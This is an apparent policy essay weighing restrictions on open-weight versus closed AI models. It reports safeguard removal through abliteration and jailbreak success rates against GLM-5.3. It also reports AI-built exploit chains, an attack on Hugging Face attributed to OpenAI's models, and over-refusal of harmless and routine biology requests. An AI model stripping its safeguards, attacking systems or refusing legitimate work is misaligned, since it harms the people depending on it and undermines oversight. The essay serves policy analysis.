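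Developers may also tune their models towards well-known benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models, compared with eight months on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were not public. The forum post *How far behind are open models* likewise estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use open models hosted by other companies, and a badly configured service can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores.

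### Restrictions in open models

Open models are also restricted, so comparing them with closed models means comparing two sets of restrictions. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on sensitive questions. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did, but with only 7% in English. People who use the model in English might therefore hardly notice a restriction that people who use it in Chinese often encounter.

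Chinese developers also train their models to refuse some dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests in which CAISI stated a malicious purpose, but helped develop working attacks when no malicious purpose was stated. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models but fewer than other Chinese ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has clearly had strong refusal training, since it refused most of OR-Bench's harmless prompts.

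People who run these models can remove the refusals, but CAISI did not. The government tests therefore compare two groups of models that had both received some safety training, and can't show how an open model without it would have performed.

### Why people use open models

Many people choose open models for reasons unrelated to refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy because of their cost, near-frontier performance and freedom to customise. UK AISI also lists privacy, as well as protection from a provider changing or withdrawing the model.

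The price difference can be very large. On short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. But some closed models are cheap too. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, described China's open models as drastically cheaper and put them four months behind, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

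Low prices and free downloads make revenue a poor guide to how much people use open models. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. If open models did half of all AI work at a tenth of the price, they would bring in about 9% of the revenue (0.05 / 0.55). A developer may earn nothing when customers run its model on their own computers. Heavy use of open models also isn't evidence that closed models perform worse, since a customer may sensibly accept a somewhat worse answer for a much lower price.

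### How large a handicap the gap could hide

The closed models' lead is the result of two opposing effects:

measured lead = closed developers' other advantages − cost of restrictions

Closed models lead open ones, so their developers gain more ability from chips, data, money and experience than they lose to restrictions. If those advantages alone would put closed models 12 ECI points ahead, for example, a lead of 8 would mean that restrictions had lowered their scores by 4 points.

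Two OpenAI models give a rough idea of how much closed developers' advantage in computing power raises their scores. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 and, by Epoch's estimates, used about a thirteenth as much computing power to train it. It scored 9.2 points lower than GPT-5. If a similar shortage lowers Chinese developers' scores by about as much, computing power alone would put them about 9 points behind. The actual gap is 8 points, which suggests that restrictions lower closed models' scores by about 1 point. This figure is very uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135 to 148, OpenAI may not have tried to make the model as good as possible, and closed developers have advantages besides chips. A handicap of 4 points is also compatible with the evidence, and would equal two or three months of progress, since Epoch's 8-point gap corresponds to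 a lag of four to six months.

GPT-5.5's scores in CAISI's tests rule out a loss of accuracy as large as the one in the Safety Tax experiment, where training on short refusals nearly halved a model's accuracy on MATH500. GPT-5.5, which had refusal training, scored 100% on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems and 95.5% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. A version without that training could not have done better on the mathematics problems and could have gained at most 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond.

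GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and 40.7% on the harder ExploitBench, so safety training could in principle have lowered its score by up to 22 points on the first and 59 on the second. Losses near those limits are unlikely, because the less restricted open models score far lower on both tests.

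## What the evidence means for rules on open and closed models

Most of the loss of usefulness that researchers have measured in commercial closed models comes from blocked requests rather than reduced ability, and it mainly affects people who work with attack code or pathogens. Governments still have to decide what to restrict. One side argues that limits on closed models only push people to less restricted models. The other argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that keeping control is worth a small loss of usefulness.

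### The argument that restrictions only move people elsewhere

Sernau made an early version of this argument in the Google memo, and Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, made a new one in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (July 2026). Krikorian points out that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, so that power doesn't apply to anyone else. Most of the developers that publish leading open-weight models are outside the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

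The argument is that restrictions make closed models less useful, so frustrated users move to less restricted models that let them do the same things. If this is right, restricting only closed models would change which models people use without preventing any harm.

Filters do make closed models less useful, but they interfere far more with biology and security work than with most other requests. Someone who leaves a closed model because of refusals may not get fewer of them from an open one, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused more of OR-Bench's harmless prompts than any closed model in the comparison.

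Refusals probably explain little of the overall use of open models, although people do switch when a refusal blocks urgent work, as Hugging Face did during the July attack. Krikorian cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the money. On those figures, open models bring in about a twelfth as much per unit of work as closed ones. With a price difference that large, many customers would choose open models even if closed ones refused nothing.

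Criminals have a stronger reason to switch, but Krikorian overstates the point in writing that the people Anthropic worries about "were never customers". Some dangerous users evidently do start with a closed model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic said it had banned and reported accounts that misused its models. It could detect them partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees.

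Whether switching defeats a restriction also depends on what the freer model can do:

share of harm prevented = 1 − (s × a)

where s is the share of would-be misusers who switch, and a is the harm they can do with the freer model as a fraction of what the closed one would have allowed. If 80% of them switch to a model that is 90% as dangerous, the restriction prevents 28% of the harm. If the freer model is only a quarter as dangerous, the restriction prevents 80%.

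The most useful evidence on hacking comes from Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Researchers at Anthropic then tested it, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it can build a complete working attack on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. The first row of the table comes from their tests, as reported by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The other rows are Z.ai's own figures, which nobody has independently verified, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen.

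| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete attacks | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 | 0.89 |
| CyberGym, finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5, 83.8% | 1.01 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% | 0.70 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5, 247 | 0.53 |

The ratios are only a rough guide to a, because a test score does not measure harm. They suggest that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the model Anthropic announced in April but was still well behind that model's successor at turning flaws into attacks. The joint British and American tests in July also suggest a gap. The best American models at the time ran code of their own choice on about half of ExploitBench's tasks, while GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 12% of its attempts. The testers may have used different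 set-ups, so the true difference could be smaller.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have also found GLM-5.3 capable at hacking. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Help Net Security reported a similar result from Irregular's simulated attacks.

Restricting a closed model therefore delays misuse by roughly as long as open models take to catch up. Anthropic tried to use that time by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. How much the delay helps depends on how many of those vulnerabilities the software's owners fix before an open model can find them. Critics of the restrictions are right that restricting only closed models prevents little harm from anything open models can already do well.

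### The argument that nobody can recall released weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for caution in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that it is very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that developers cannot withdraw the weights after release. Anyone using this to justify restrictions must also show that control over closed models stops serious misuse, that open access would help attackers more than defenders, and that users lose little.

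Almost nobody disputes that releasing a model's weights is permanent. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in which companies defend open-weight models, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. The UK's AISI says that developers who release weights give up, among other things, the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards, choose users and withdraw the model. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist manipulative prompts.

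Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 using abliteration, a method of changing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. Kumari reports that the altered model refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". The refusal training in an open-weight model therefore offers little protection against anyone willing to look for a version without it.

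Control over closed models seems to prevent some misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the comparison. Claude's protection may include classifiers as well as the model's training, but the difference matters little for assessing misuse.

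The letter's signatories reply that people can also breach or misuse closed models, which can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Events in 2026 support them, including the reported bypass of Fable 5's guardrails and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The developer of a closed model can still fix a weakness for every user at once, which nobody can do for copies of an open model.

The two sides disagree most about whether attackers or defenders gain more from open access. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and repair flaws. This is plausible for software that its maker can update quickly, but less convincing for older equipment. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find exploitable flaws in wireless drivers and network device software, which many owners update late or never.

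Attackers can also work quickly from a published flaw. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two vulnerabilities, one of them in Chrome, to build an attack that combined them. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

Amodei's strongest example is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case. He wants testing before release to establish whether models pose this risk. Neither he nor the signatories provide a measurement of the balance between attack and defence in either field.

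Outside biology and security, users lose little from most filters on closed models, but a government ban on open-weight models would also deprive them of low prices, privacy, and the ability to keep a model unchanged or adapt it. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used to investigate the attack. He warns that the harm from such a ban may not become evident until an emergency.

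Amodei does not want a ban either. He wrote that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would protect US AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, because criminals are unlikely to be among those businesses. He would instead require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones.

Delaying a model's release for testing is worthwhile if the tests prevent more expected harm than the benefit users lose by waiting. Suppose a model would bring its users 1 unit of benefit a month, and there is a 5% chance that publishing it would cause 100 units of harm. Users would lose 3 units of benefit during three months of testing. If the tests would catch 80% of dangerous models, they would prevent 4 units of expected harm (0.05 × 0.8 × 100), so the delay is worthwhile. If the chance of harm is only 2%, the tests would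 prevent 1.6 units, which is less than the benefit lost.

The delay prevents almost no harm if another company has already published an equally dangerous model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it has as much to fear from them as other countries do.

### Who signed the July letter, and what they sell

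News reports give very different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter on 24 July. Krikorian wrote a week later that 35 companies had signed the letter Huang shared, and CBS News reported more than 70, including Google. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, reported more than 270 on 3 August. The counts are consistent if each was taken at a different stage and Krikorian used an early version of the list.

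Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the weekend after the launch. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that this left Anthropic as the only leading American developer that declined to sign.

The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and distinguish legitimate distillation from unlawful copying. They based their case on price, competition, security and customers' control over their own data. They did not claim that safety training makes closed models less capable, so evidence that it does not greatly reduce performance does little to weaken their argument.

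Many of them would profit from wider use of open models. The State of AI, a commentary site, notes that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if a handful of providers served everyone. Microsoft earns money from both open and closed models because it sells closed ones through its cloud service and hosts open ones there too. AI Central's *Cui Bono* adds that Palantir, which sells software to governments and companies, had just expanded a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US agencies. Two days before the letter, 179 start-ups had sent the White House their own letter, arguing that they depended on foreign open models as a cheaper alternative to the leading closed ones.

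OpenAI and Google depend mostly on closed models, so their signatures are harder to explain by self-interest. But signing required little of them, because the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model.

Anthropic has the clearest commercial reason for caution, because it sells only closed models and low-priced open ones compete with them. Besides mandatory testing, Amodei called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. AI Central points out that both would protect Anthropic's investment in its own models. Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control, and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

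The State of AI describes Mozilla, a non-profit, as having no commercial stake, but Mozilla owns Mozilla.ai, a company that builds tools for open models. Krikorian advises developers to use open software around their models and keep a second model ready, which would help products of that kind. He also thinks control of this software matters more than the argument over which models to release, because the software determines what a model can remember and do.

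The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, does not sell AI but opposes most economic regulation on principle. It argues that government restrictions on open models could harm innovation and liberty, and considers them a greater risk than the models themselves. It cites a January 2026 study that put open models above 90% of closed models' capabilities. That figure is hard to interpret, as was LMSYS's report that Vicuna achieved 92% of ChatGPT's score. Cato also wrongly blames Claude for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's models carried out.

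### The rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open licence is exempt from the documentation and information requirements, but still needs the copyright policy and the training data summary.

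The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 exclude open-weight models from the AI Act's open-source exemption if their licences forbid commercial use or limit the number of users, or if the developer charges for them. Meta's Llama licence, which requires the very largest companies to ask for separate permission, would probably not qualify.

No part of the exemption applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer. Developers of these models must test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

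Fewer open models exceed the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold than their abilities might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is well above the threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, though the two scored almost the same on Epoch's capabilities index. Unless the European Commission designates Kimi K2.5 as a model with systemic risk, its developer does not have to test it for such risks.

The Act also does little to regulate people who remove a model's refusals. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A low-rank update of the kind Sernau priced at $100 uses a tiny fraction of that.

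The US government has repeatedly declined to restrict open weights. In a July 2024 report for the Biden administration, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect and assess evidence of the risks and be ready to act. It focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and other technology.

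In January 2025 the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, developers could not export the weights of models above a certain computing threshold to the most restricted group of countries, but the rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of open models, recommending that the government encourage them and let developers decide whether to release their models.

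The administration was much stricter with closed models in June 2026, when it used export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commerce Department relied on an existing export regulation and a 2018 law that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That month President Trump also signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of AI models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the process includes "open-source scanning and deconfliction", according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

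The framework for these reviews applies before a model's release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text, which the White House does not plan to publish, explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. A voluntary system also depends on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that China does not care about that goodwill.

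TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) found no blanket US ban on Chinese open-weight models as of 28 July. Axios lists other measures the administration has considered, such as making American companies that host Chinese models liable for any security breach.

American policy in the summer of 2026 therefore came close to what Krikorian and Sernau describe. The government could keep a closed American model from customers, but it had no comparable power over a foreign open-weight model that they could already download. This gives lawmakers a reason to judge a restriction by what the available alternatives can do, as the 2024 report recommended.

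### Fewer limits for people a company has checked

Closed developers can limit how much their filters hinder legitimate work by loosening them for professionals whose identity and work they have verified. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, to Glasswing partners. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a 'Safe' Version* (2026) reports that the company also gave access to "select biology researchers" while it prepared a broader programme.

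OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme Hugging Face joined after the attack. In 2025, OpenAI also announced that vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences could use a less restricted version of GPT-5.

Such programmes could recover most of the lost usefulness where the filter, rather than the model, causes most refusals, as it did when GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine biology tasks. If a programme admitted 70% of biologists and blocked 2% of their tasks, while the other biologists still had 40% blocked, the average share of tasks blocked would fall from 40% to about 13% (0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%).

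The remaining 30% would gain nothing. They might include students, independent researchers and small companies that lack the paperwork, and applicants in countries the developer does not serve. Approval also has to come before an emergency, because a security team that applies during an attack may finish its work with an open model before anyone reviews the application.

Verification creates its own risks. An approved account is worth stealing, and an approved employee can misuse it, so the developer still has to monitor how people use the model. The choice of who gets access can also become political. Mayer Brown quotes a company that, at the government's request, released its models first to a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. People who distrust concentrated power may object more to such selective access than to a filter that treats everyone alike.

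An open developer can vet users only until it publishes the weights. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, and compares this approach with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. The delay gave Z.ai's partners a head start, but vetting no longer limited who could use the model once anyone could download it.

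### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to work even when users can change the model's parameters. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and further training can bring it out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start.

The researchers filtered the training text in two steps. They first searched for terms associated with biological threats, which cleared most documents with little computation. They then used a small language model to decide which of the documents with several of these terms to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without. This comparison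 is cleaner than those in most experiments on safety training because the researchers controlled all the training data.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Safeguards that developers add after the original training often fail within a few dozen steps.

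Those 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the original training text, so a well-equipped attacker could train on more. Collecting enough accurate material and knowing what to look for would be harder. The models could also use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it, so the filter works only as long as the user doesn't have the relevant documents. It is unclear whether the results would hold for models hundreds of times larger, which might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining text.

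Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users such as virologists, because it leaves gaps in the model's knowledge of their subject. A virologist can fill those gaps by putting the missing papers in the prompt, which is easier for someone with training and access to a library than for a beginner with bad intentions. If a closed provider's filter blocks a biologist's request, the biologist can't get around it this way. Amodei mentions another possible approach, training models in modules, which Anthropic and AE Studio have researched, but he says only that such methods may be promising.

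Filtering suits biology better than hacking because the dangerous knowledge in biology is more specialised. A model can learn to write, calculate and program without reading how to make a virus more transmissible. But attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. To prevent a program from writing past the end of its memory, a programmer needs to understand how that error happens, which is also what an attacker needs to know to exploit it. A filter strict enough to remove this material would probably make the model worse at ordinary programming.

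Models can also learn to hack through trial and error. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise on cyber tasks, so some of its ability did not come from documents that a filter could have removed.
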